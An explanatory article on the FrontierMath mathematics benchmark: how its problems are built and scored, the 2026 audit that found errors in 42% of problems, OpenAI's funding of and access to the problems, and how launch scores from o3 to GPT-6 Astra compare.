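# FrontierMath in AI model launches: did the benchmark become a target, and did it speed up AI mathematics?

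## How FrontierMath is built and scored

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. It contains several hundred original mathematics problems, from hard undergraduate exercises to small research projects, and nearly all of them are secret. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in artificial intelligence, released the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, commissioned the core of the set.

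Developers have quoted FrontierMath scores in launch announcements ever since, and people disagree about how the benchmark has affected AI mathematics. Critics say it gave AI companies a target and made strong AI mathematics arrive sooner. OpenAI denies that it used the problems to guide the development of o1 and o3, its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Epoch AI defends the benchmark on the grounds that the public needs to know what these systems can do. These claims are hard to judge without knowing how the test works, because a FrontierMath score depends not only on the model but also on the software around it, how much the model may write before it must answer and, as it turned out in 2026, whether the answer key is right.

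### Why Epoch AI wanted a harder test

In 2024 the best language models scored close to full marks on the standard mathematics tests, a problem usually called saturation. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that the top models scored above 90% on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Once every leading model scores in the nineties, the small differences between them may come from slips or faulty questions, and the tests can't show a large gain in ability.

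Mathematics also had practical advantages as a subject. Long calculations test sustained reasoning because they need many exact steps, each depending on the one before. A computer can check the answers, whereas in many other fields checking an answer takes subjective judgment or an expensive experiment.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested six of the leading models at the time on FrontierMath, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model could experiment in a Python environment, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. This result is consistent with what mathematicians said after looking at the harder questions. Terence Tao, who holds a Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), thought that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field working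 with an AI and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that the questions he saw "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve".

The 2% from the first runs is the natural starting point for any account of progress on FrontierMath. One small caveat is that Epoch AI later used different code, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its results page for the original problem set.

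### Writing and checking a problem

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They worked under rules meant to ensure that a model had not seen a problem before and could not find the answer without doing the mathematics.

Every FrontierMath problem has to be new and unpublished, so that models are unlikely to have seen it in training. Epoch AI also wanted problems to be "guessproof", so the answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object that someone who skips the work has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A program also has to be able to check the answer, so it must be either a whole number or an object such as a matrix or a formula in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The program compares the submitted answer with the known solution, or confirms by computation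 that the two match.

In one of the sample problems that Epoch AI published, the solver has to find a prime number *p* for which a certain sequence of whole numbers is "*p*-adically continuous". The sequence comes from a recurrence, a rule that produces each term from earlier ones. Two whole numbers are *p*-adically close when a high power of *p* divides their difference. With *p* = 3, for example, 1 and 82 are close because they differ by 81, which is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, while 1 and 2 are far apart. A sequence is *p*-adically continuous if terms at *p*-adically close positions are always *p*-adically close too.

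The sequence 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and so on, in which each term is 4 times the one before, is a toy case far easier than anything in the benchmark. For *p* = 3, terms three places apart differ by a multiple of 9 (64 − 1 = 63), terms nine places apart differ by a multiple of 27 (262,144 − 1 = 262,143), and the pattern continues, so the sequence is continuous for 3. For *p* = 5, the terms leave remainders 1, 4, 1, 4 and so on when divided by 5. Positions 0 and 25 are close, and so are positions 0 and 125, but the terms there always leave different remainders, so they are never close. The sequence is not continuous for any other prime either, for the same reason, so the answer is 3.

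The real problem has the same form but a much more complicated recurrence. In both cases, a program marks the answer by comparing one whole number with another. The toy version would fail the rule against guessable answers, since anybody would try 3.

A drawback of this design is that it tests whether a model can find the right answer, not whether it can prove it. A model can compute small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate, and it gets the point if the pattern holds. Reviewers look for such shortcuts but cannot foresee all of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model solving one of the hardest problems, which no earlier model had solved. In a preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work.

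Expert mathematicians review each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. For the 2024 release, Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample. The reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20, an estimate that turned out to be far too low. Besiroglu and colleagues called the rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and promised more reviews and bounties for people who found mistakes.

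### Tiers, public problems and private problems

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers by difficulty. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate problems to "exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student", and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The original set, v1, had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025.

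Ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 are public, so anyone can see what the test looks like and read how models approached it. Epoch AI's published scores come from the remaining private problems, which in v1 numbered 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. These are hidden from the public and from most AI companies, but OpenAI has access to many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. By Epoch AI's count for v1, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the rest.

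Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4 and 38% on Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI gave standard errors of 6 and 3 points for those scores, respectively. A gap of four or five points between two models on Tier 4 is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

### Running a model

A language model on its own only produces text, so FrontierMath needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and enforces limits on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* contains the full instructions each model receives.

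The model gets the problem, the type of answer required and about a page of rules. It may write out its reasoning and run Python code, with libraries for large integers, finite fields, *p*-adic numbers, graphs and symbolic algebra. Each run can last up to 30 seconds, the model sees only what its code prints, and nothing carries over to the next run. Once it has settled on an answer, the model submits the code of a small Python function that returns it. The grader runs the function, again for up to 30 seconds, and awards one point or none. The model has to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score. A missing answer counts as wrong.

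Each model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. A token is a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. At 660,000 tokens, the scaffold forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. Models kept running into the earlier limit, so on 13 November 2025 Epoch AI multiplied it by ten and reran a selection of recent, strong models. Scores from before and after that date therefore come from different conditions, even though the problems were the same.

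Technical errors can also distort a score. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but 8 of its 48 attempts hit connection errors, which generally meant a score of zero on those attempts. Gemini 3 Pro had connection errors on 3 of 48 attempts, after at least ten retries each.

Epoch AI cautions on its benchmarking site that small changes in prompts or settings can shift results significantly. This matters most when developers test their own models, because they can use a different scaffold. OpenAI tested o3 itself and reported a different score from the one Epoch AI later obtained. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing time per problem, or a different subset of the problems (180, against Epoch AI's 290).

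### The audit of 2026

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid. On 12 June it released a corrected set, v2, and by then the share of problems found to have errors had risen to 42%. The other figures here are calculated from the numbers of corrections and removals that Epoch AI published.

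| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Private problems in v2 | 285 | 41 | 326 |

In total, 147 of the 350 problems were faulty, about eight times the rate suggested by the second reviews of 2024. The later, harder problems in Tier 4 don't explain the difference, since their error rate was slightly lower (38%) than that of Tiers 1–3 (43%). Reviewers probably missed errors because a problem that takes a specialist a day to solve takes nearly as long to check properly, and few of them have that much time. Epoch AI dropped 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers.

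Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions "small but critical errors". Some repairs from January 2026, before the audit, suggest what such errors look like. In one Tier 4 problem, the grader was faulty. Epoch AI regraded the old answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. In another, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both problems, which together are worth about four percentage points on a set of 48. A third error was in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved it as printed, but the printed version was not what its author had intended.

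OpenAI seems to have paid for the audit. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients, has a 2026 entry for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" under OpenAI. (A philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, had given $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025.) The results give little reason to suspect that the repairs were meant to favor OpenAI's models. Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board and that models ranked similarly on v1 and v2, and the new leader was Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The use of AI in the review may have left a disproportionate share of the remaining errors in the problems that models find hardest, because an AI reviewer is probably better at noticing a wrong answer when it can solve the problem itself. Human reviewers checked the flags, but that would not catch an error that nobody flagged.

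### Why v1 and v2 scores do not belong on one line

GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high on v2 of Tier 4 as on v1. When the model came out in April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported a Tier 4 score of 35.4%, which matches 17 of the 48 private problems in v1. In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported a score of about 75% on v2, or roughly 31 of 41 problems, based on Epoch AI's results.

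The corrections cannot explain the whole jump in GPT-5.5's score. Suppose it had failed all seven of the problems Epoch AI removed. Its 17 correct answers would then be out of 41, or 41%. If it had also failed all twelve of the corrected problems in v1 and solved every one of them in v2, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. That still leaves a problem or two unexplained, and realistic assumptions would probably leave several more. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the tests were run. The Decoder notes that the June figures come from Epoch AI's standard scaffold at maximum reasoning effort, and the launch figure may well come from other settings. Luck also plays a part, since a model does not solve exactly the same problems each time.

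The errors also limited the highest possible score on v1, though nobody knew this at the time. Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 passed the audit unchanged. If every faulty problem was impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%. That assumption is too strong, because a solver can sometimes work out what a problem was meant to ask. According to the May announcement, only about a third of the problems had fatal errors, which would put the maximum nearer 67%. On either estimate, the 51.7% that GPT-5.5 scored on these tiers at its launch was much closer to the maximum than it appeared.

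No fixed correction turns a v1 score into a v2 score, because the gain depends on the model. The models of 2024, which solved under 2% of the problems, would have gained almost nothing from a better answer key, while a strong model gains on most of the repaired problems. A chart that plots v1 and v2 scores as one series therefore shows a jump in June 2026 that is partly due to the repairs and is largest for the best models. The Decoder comes close to combining the two versions in this way when it compares Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 with the score of under 10% that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had as recently as early 2026. If the older score comes from v1, as its date suggests, the improvement is real but the comparison exaggerates its size. A sound comparison uses scores from the same version under the same settings.

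### What "optimizing toward a benchmark" can mean

A benchmark can become a target in three ways: contamination, tuning and steering of effort. Contamination means that test problems or their solutions get into a model's training data, so that it reproduces an answer instead of deriving it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treat this as the usual meaning of the word in AI evaluation. Tuning means that a developer keeps the problems out of training but uses the scores to choose between models, methods or settings. Steering of effort means that a company puts more people and computing power into mathematics because a high score on a famous test brings prestige, which requires no access to the problems. Contamination makes a score overstate what the model can do, and tuning can have the same effect to a lesser degree. With steering of effort, the score remains accurate because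 the model has become better at mathematics.

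## OpenAI's commission, its access to the problems and the late disclosure

OpenAI is the only AI company that has private FrontierMath problems, so it is the only one that could train or tune a model on them. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not disclose OpenAI's funding or access, and many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about either. The funding became public about six weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI's access to the answers became public a month after that, when a contractor complained.

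### Who paid

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI mentioned this in a footnote to its January 2025 clarification. Friedman does not appear on Epoch AI's list of funders, which covers donations of $70,000 or more, so the pilot was probably small.

Epoch AI needed more money to build the full benchmark, so it approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and provided both money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's list of funders has an entry for "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark" in 2024/25, but it gives no sum for OpenAI or any other commercial client.

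The work was probably still going on when OpenAI announced o3. According to Epoch AI, a version of the problem set dated 26 November 2024 had 180 problems, and the version dated 28 February 2025 had the full 300.

Contributors had little reason to guess that an AI company was paying for FrontierMath. Anyone who looked up Epoch AI would have found a research nonprofit funded mainly by donations. By the end of 2024, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had given Epoch AI about $13 million in four grants.

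### The November paper and the December acknowledgement

The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch in November 2024 but did not receive it in time, and the paper that introduced the benchmark did not mention OpenAI.

Epoch AI received permission to disclose OpenAI's support shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with 2% for the best earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its paper, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

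A reader could take "support" to mean a grant, free computing time or some advice. The line did not reveal that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions to most of them. This omission mattered more than leaving out the sponsor's name, because OpenAI had run the test itself and reported a result that surprised nearly everybody. People who thought the problems were secret would naturally assume that OpenAI had not seen them. Epoch AI later admitted that in December it had not explained the access and ownership terms.

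### What contributors had believed

In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the problem set posted a complaint on the forum LessWrong under the name meemi. According to Fortune (2025), meemi wrote that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about its link with OpenAI. Meemi thought that most contractors had expected the questions and answers to stay entirely private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

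The rules for contributors encouraged that belief. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors, where an AI company's web crawler might pick them up. According to The Decoder, the agreements covered only the problems and did not require anyone to keep a sponsor secret. While the mathematicians took these precautions, Epoch AI was giving OpenAI the same problems with worked answers.

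Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six other contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Six is a small share of the more than sixty contributors, and those who were upset were probably the most likely to speak to her. But Epoch AI acknowledged in its clarification that many contributors had been unaware of the details.

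The word "exclusive" in Hong's account points to a separate grievance. A mathematician might be willing to help measure AI systems, and even to let AI companies see the problems, but still object to giving one company an advantage over its rivals. Others had safety concerns and did not want to help any company build stronger models, an objection central to the critics' case. Naming the sponsor would have let both groups decide for themselves whether to contribute.

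Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director at the time, apologized in a reply to the post. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote, adding that Epoch AI should have refused to sign without the right to tell them. He also said that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically and without naming the lab.

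### Whether the contract was to blame

Epoch AI gave two different accounts of why contributors had not known. In his reply, Besiroglu attributed this largely to the contract. He wrote that Epoch AI could not disclose the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch and was "contractually limited" in what it could say. Days later, Epoch AI stated in its clarification that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

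The two accounts are compatible if the contract stopped Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's identity and the details of its access, but not from saying that it had a sponsor. Besiroglu's remark that some mathematicians had heard about a lab fits this reading. If the reading is right, the contract only partly explains the late disclosure, because Epoch AI could have told every contributor at the outset that an AI company was paying. Contributors could then have asked what the company would get in return.

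The contract does even less to explain Epoch AI's conduct in the weeks after 20 December, when it had permission to name OpenAI. A running summary by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce records the allegation that Epoch AI still did not contact its contributors. They could have read the new line in the paper's acknowledgements, but those who had already submitted problems had no particular reason to reread that section. In its clarification, Epoch AI said it was now contacting the contributing mathematicians individually.

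Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Epoch AI feared that contributors would refuse or failed to think about them. Some carelessness is plausible in a small organization where one person negotiates with the sponsor and another recruits the mathematicians. Either way, the contributors could not withdraw work that OpenAI already had.

### The terms

By 24 January 2025 Epoch AI had published its clarification, which sets out most of the terms:

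- OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has their statements and solutions, apart from the solutions to a held-out set.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not share the questions and answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

The right to publish matters because OpenAI could not stop Epoch AI from reporting a disappointing result for an OpenAI model or a good one for a competitor's, and Epoch AI has since published both. But the ban on sharing creates an imbalance between developers. Google or Anthropic can learn how a model does on the private problems when Epoch AI tests it, whereas OpenAI can run the problems it holds on any unreleased model, and none of the published terms limits how often. Epoch AI could not correct this by giving everyone the problems, because it did not own them.

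The clarification does not mention any restriction on what OpenAI may do with the problems. The only public evidence of one is Besiroglu's statement, quoted by Fortune, that the two organizations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in training. Epoch AI, by contrast, needs a written document before it can show a problem to a third party.

The promise was spoken, so its scope is uncertain without exact wording. On the plainest reading, it rules out contamination but not tuning. A team that ran FrontierMath on ten experimental models and continued with the best one would not have trained on the problems, but the problems would still have influenced what it built. It is also unclear whether the promise covers new training problems modeled on the old ones. At the time, bruce asked how confident Epoch AI was that OpenAI would keep to the agreement in a broad sense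 and not only a technical one, and why Epoch AI had not obtained something stronger before signing.

A written clause would have been better because it would have set a definite standard that a court or a whistleblower could hold OpenAI to. It would not have settled the matter, because outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, and a large developer may itself fail to notice that test questions have slipped in. Fortune reported on 21 January that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about how it had used its access. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, soon denied that the company had used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That assurance is broader than the verbal agreement, but it covers only those two models.

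### The held-out set that was not ready

Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but had not seen a held-out set that Epoch AI could use to independently verify the abilities of OpenAI's models. He described this set in the present tense, as something Epoch AI already had.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, gave a different account on Reddit. He said that OpenAI had the dataset and had used it to evaluate o3 in-house, and that Epoch AI was "currently developing" a held-out set to check the result. He personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until that check was done. The clarification supports Glazer on the timing, since it describes a set of 50 problems Epoch AI was still "finalizing". Besiroglu may have been thinking of a plan that both sides had already accepted. Even so, when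 OpenAI announced its 25% score, Epoch AI had no finished set of unseen problems to check it against.

The clarification also changed what "held out" meant. Besiroglu had called the set unseen by OpenAI, and Glazer had said OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the problems. Under the terms Epoch AI then published, OpenAI would own these 50 problems too and receive their statements, and Epoch AI would withhold only the solutions.

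In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the result an illusion of a held-out set. He argued that the problems must be solvable to be useful, and that if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI can too, and might even hire the same ones. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets the exam questions early and pays for help with the answers.

Romer is right that withholding the solutions would not stop a developer determined to cheat, but it protects fairly well against accidents and casual tuning. Having fifty problems solved, at several hours or days each, would be a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size. However, somebody would have to order the work and others would have to do it, knowing what it was for, and any of them might talk. Without the solutions, an engineer can't add them to a training set by accident, and a research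 team can't automatically mark its models' answers after every experiment.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. That was wrong, because Epoch AI later tested the model and published its own score, though it tested the public release rather than the version OpenAI had shown in December.

### What OpenAI has and what Epoch AI keeps

The table compares OpenAI's share of the private problems in v1 with what Epoch AI holds out, using the figures Epoch AI gave when it tested GPT-5.4. The last column and the totals are calculated from those figures.

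| Private problems in v1 | Number | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch AI holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Total | 338 | 318 | 265 | 73 |

OpenAI had the statements of 94% of the private problems and the solutions to 78%. In Tiers 1–3, the held-out set is slightly larger than the 50 problems Epoch AI had promised.

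The protection is stronger in Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the remaining 20 problems from OpenAI. This answers Romer's objection, because OpenAI cannot hire anyone to solve a problem it has never received. It also makes these problems the best part of the benchmark for testing whether OpenAI's access has inflated its scores, although with so few problems, anything but a large effect would be hard to detect.

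To test a model on held-out problems, Epoch AI must send it the questions, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could in principle keep a copy. Epoch AI treated this as a real risk in at least one case, when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through an outside hosting company called Fireworks "for data security". It tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 partly through OpenAI's own web app. OpenAI has contractual and reputational reasons not to keep the questions, and Epoch AI does not send the solutions with them. "Held out" therefore means only that Epoch AI has not given OpenAI the problems for its own use, and the questions may still have passed through OpenAI's servers.

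For v2, the corrected set of June 2026, Epoch AI states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset but gives no breakdown. A rough range can be worked out from the old figures. Epoch AI removed 5 private problems from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. If it gave OpenAI nothing further, it still holds out between 48 and 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and between 13 and 20 complete problems in Tier 4. With only 13 problems, each would account for almost eight percentage points of the held-out score in Tier 4, so comparing the held-out part of v2 with the rest requires the actual split.

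### Later payments

OpenAI has remained a client of Epoch AI. Besides the data audit, Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath: Open Problems Verifier" for OpenAI in 2026, again without giving the amount.

The verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, belongs to a separate collection called *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Epoch AI launched the collection with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The pilot set had 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One is to find a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, which mathematicians believe exists but have never found. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, and OpenAI's 2026 payment was presumably for such access.

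The terms are quite different from those of 2024. Epoch AI has committed to offering the verifiers to all buyers on the same basis, with no exclusive access. The problem statements are public, and there is no answer key to give a sponsor. If a buyer's model solves a problem, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three have the right to publish the solution together.

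Other developers also pay Epoch AI. Google DeepMind paid in 2026 for an evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI reported that it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement with xAI and would have published the result whatever it was. Those companies paid for tests of their own systems, while OpenAI's original commission also gave it ownership of the questions. Epoch AI now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a sponsor access to data.

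## FrontierMath scores in model announcements, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the first developer to present a FrontierMath score at a model launch, and has cited the benchmark more often than its rivals. Its scores run from about 25% for o3 in December 2024 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These two scores are not directly comparable, because the first covers 180 problems, many of them at undergraduate or graduate level, and the second covers 41 research-level problems from Tier 4, after Epoch AI had corrected the set. Testing methods also varied. OpenAI ran some models on its own software, Epoch AI ran others on its standard scaffold, and in a few cases Epoch AI staff entered the problems into a chat website by hand.

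The table lists the main results by date. Small gaps in the Tier 4 column mean little, and the v2 scores at the bottom are not directly comparable with the v1 scores above them.

| Date | Model or system | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Who ran the test | Where the score appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3, unreleased version | early v1 (180 problems) | about 25% | – | OpenAI | OpenAI's launch event |
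| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | early v1 | about 32% | – | OpenAI | OpenAI's launch page |
| Apr 2025 | o3, public version | v1 | about 10% | – | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's results |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | v1 | 15–19% | – | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's results |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | v1 | – | 2% | Epoch AI, paid by xAI | Epoch AI's results |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | v1 | about 27% | – | OpenAI, marked by Epoch AI | OpenAI's launch page |
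| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | v1 | about 26% | – | OpenAI | OpenAI's launch page |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | v1 | 29% | 10% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's posts |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | v1 | – | 13% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's post |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's results |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | v1 | 40.3% | – | OpenAI, probably with Epoch AI | OpenAI's science post |
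| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | – | 31% | Epoch AI, by hand | Epoch AI's post |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI, before release | Epoch AI's post |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | v1 | 51.7% | 35.4% | OpenAI, probably with Epoch AI | OpenAI's launch page |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | v1 | – | 48% | Epoch AI, paid by Google DeepMind | Abstract of Google's paper |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's results |
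| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | v2 | – | 83.0% | OpenAI, probably with Epoch AI | OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | v2 | – | 97.6% | OpenAI, probably with Epoch AI | Second paragraph of OpenAI's launch page |

### How OpenAI arrived at 25% for o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25% on FrontierMath, which it had run itself. *o3 oh my*, by thezvi, quotes a thread about the results that identifies the problem set as "FrontierMath 2024-11-26", an early version with 180 problems, so o3 answered about 45 correctly. The thread also describes the problems as "held-out" and lists FrontierMath among the tests that were certain to be free of contamination. Readers did not yet know that OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions.

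OpenAI said little about its method, but its chart showed o3's bar in two shades. One observer at the time read the darker part as ending at about 7%. Only the lighter part reached 25%, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. *OpenAI's o3*, a post on the launch in the newsletter Interconnects, warned that readers commonly missed a similar detail in OpenAI's o1 charts. There, the solid part of a bar gave the score for one attempt per problem, and the shaded part gave the score when the model made 64 attempts and submitted its most common answer.

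Voting of this kind can help a great deal on FrontierMath because the answers are so hard to guess. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 20 of 64 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other 44. A single attempt succeeds less than a third of the time, but a vote over all 64 picks the right answer because no wrong answer appears more than once. On a multiple-choice test, the wrong answers would be concentrated on a few options, so voting would help less.

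If the o3 chart followed the same convention, o3 solved about 13 of the 180 problems (7%) on a single attempt and about 45 (25%) with many attempts. The usual comparison of "2% before, 25% after" would mix two kinds of score, since the earlier models' 2% came from ordinary runs. A rise from 2% to 7% would still have been large, but much less startling. The lighter part of the bar could instead represent something else, such as more reasoning time on each attempt.

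Other evidence from the same week shows how much computation OpenAI was willing to use for o3. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called *ARC-AGI*, tested o3 on them at OpenAI's direction, first with 6 attempts per task and then with 1,024, which used 172 times as much computation. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes Nat McAleese, the OpenAI researcher who later denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3, as calling o3 "the most expensive model ever at test-time", meaning when it answers questions rather than during training. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts or the cost for FrontierMath.

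### Why Epoch AI measured about 10%

Epoch AI published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released the model to the public. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that o3 scored about 10%, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini. Headline writers treated the gap as a sign that OpenAI had overstated o3's ability.

Both figures can be right because they come from different tests. Crouse noted that OpenAI had used a pre-release version of o3 in December. Epoch AI suggested that the scaffold, the computing time and the choice of problems might explain the difference, but it could not confirm this because it had no part in OpenAI's runs.

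The difference in problem sets cannot explain the gap by itself. A score of 10% on the 290 problems that Epoch AI used means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the 180 problems that OpenAI used in December, the public version of o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

Computation looks like a bigger cause of the gap between 10% and 25%. In April 2025 Epoch AI still gave each model about 100,000 tokens per problem, a tenth of its later budget, and took one answer. On a single run, o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. Over 20 runs it solved 33% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Taking the most common answer across those runs would score at most 33%, since a correct answer that appears only once in 20 runs will usually lose to a more frequent wrong one. But a similar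 doubling would close most of the gap.

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025 and reported that, with a Python tool, it solved about 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI's April ranking placed o3-mini between o4-mini and o3, so it scored at most in the high teens. The gap was about as large as the one for o3. A switch to a weaker model is a less plausible explanation for o3-mini, because customers could use it from the day OpenAI quoted its score. That leaves differences in the scaffold, the amount of computation and the choice of problems as possible explanations.

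Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap between o3's scores, because nobody else has the December model or its settings. Most likely, 25% was a true score for an expensive setup that ordinary users could not buy. If the dark part of the bar did show single attempts, the results nearly agree, at about 7% for the December version and about 10% for the public one, on somewhat different problems.

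### Tools, luck and the first Tier 4 scores

OpenAI kept reporting FrontierMath scores through 2025. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and type commands into a computer, and reported a score of about 27% on Tiers 1–3. OpenAI ran the model and Epoch AI graded the answers. GPT-5, launched in August, scored about 26% with access to Python but not a browser.

GPT-5 did no better than ChatGPT agent, which was released three weeks earlier, probably because the two had different tools. When Epoch AI pooled many runs of each model that October, 16 runs of ChatGPT agent had solved 49% of the problems at least once, including 14 that no other model had solved. GPT-5 reached 46% in 32 runs and added only one new problem. Epoch AI's explanation is that ChatGPT agent was the only model in the comparison with web search. Some FrontierMath problems are meant to require adapting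 a published result, and a model that can look up the paper has less to reconstruct. Epoch AI allows web search because the problems themselves are not online.

Tier 4 gave developers a new score to beat. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released the tier on 11 July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Across all runs up to then, models had solved only three problems in total, and they had relied on correct assumptions that they had not justified. xAI's Grok 4 solved one problem that month.

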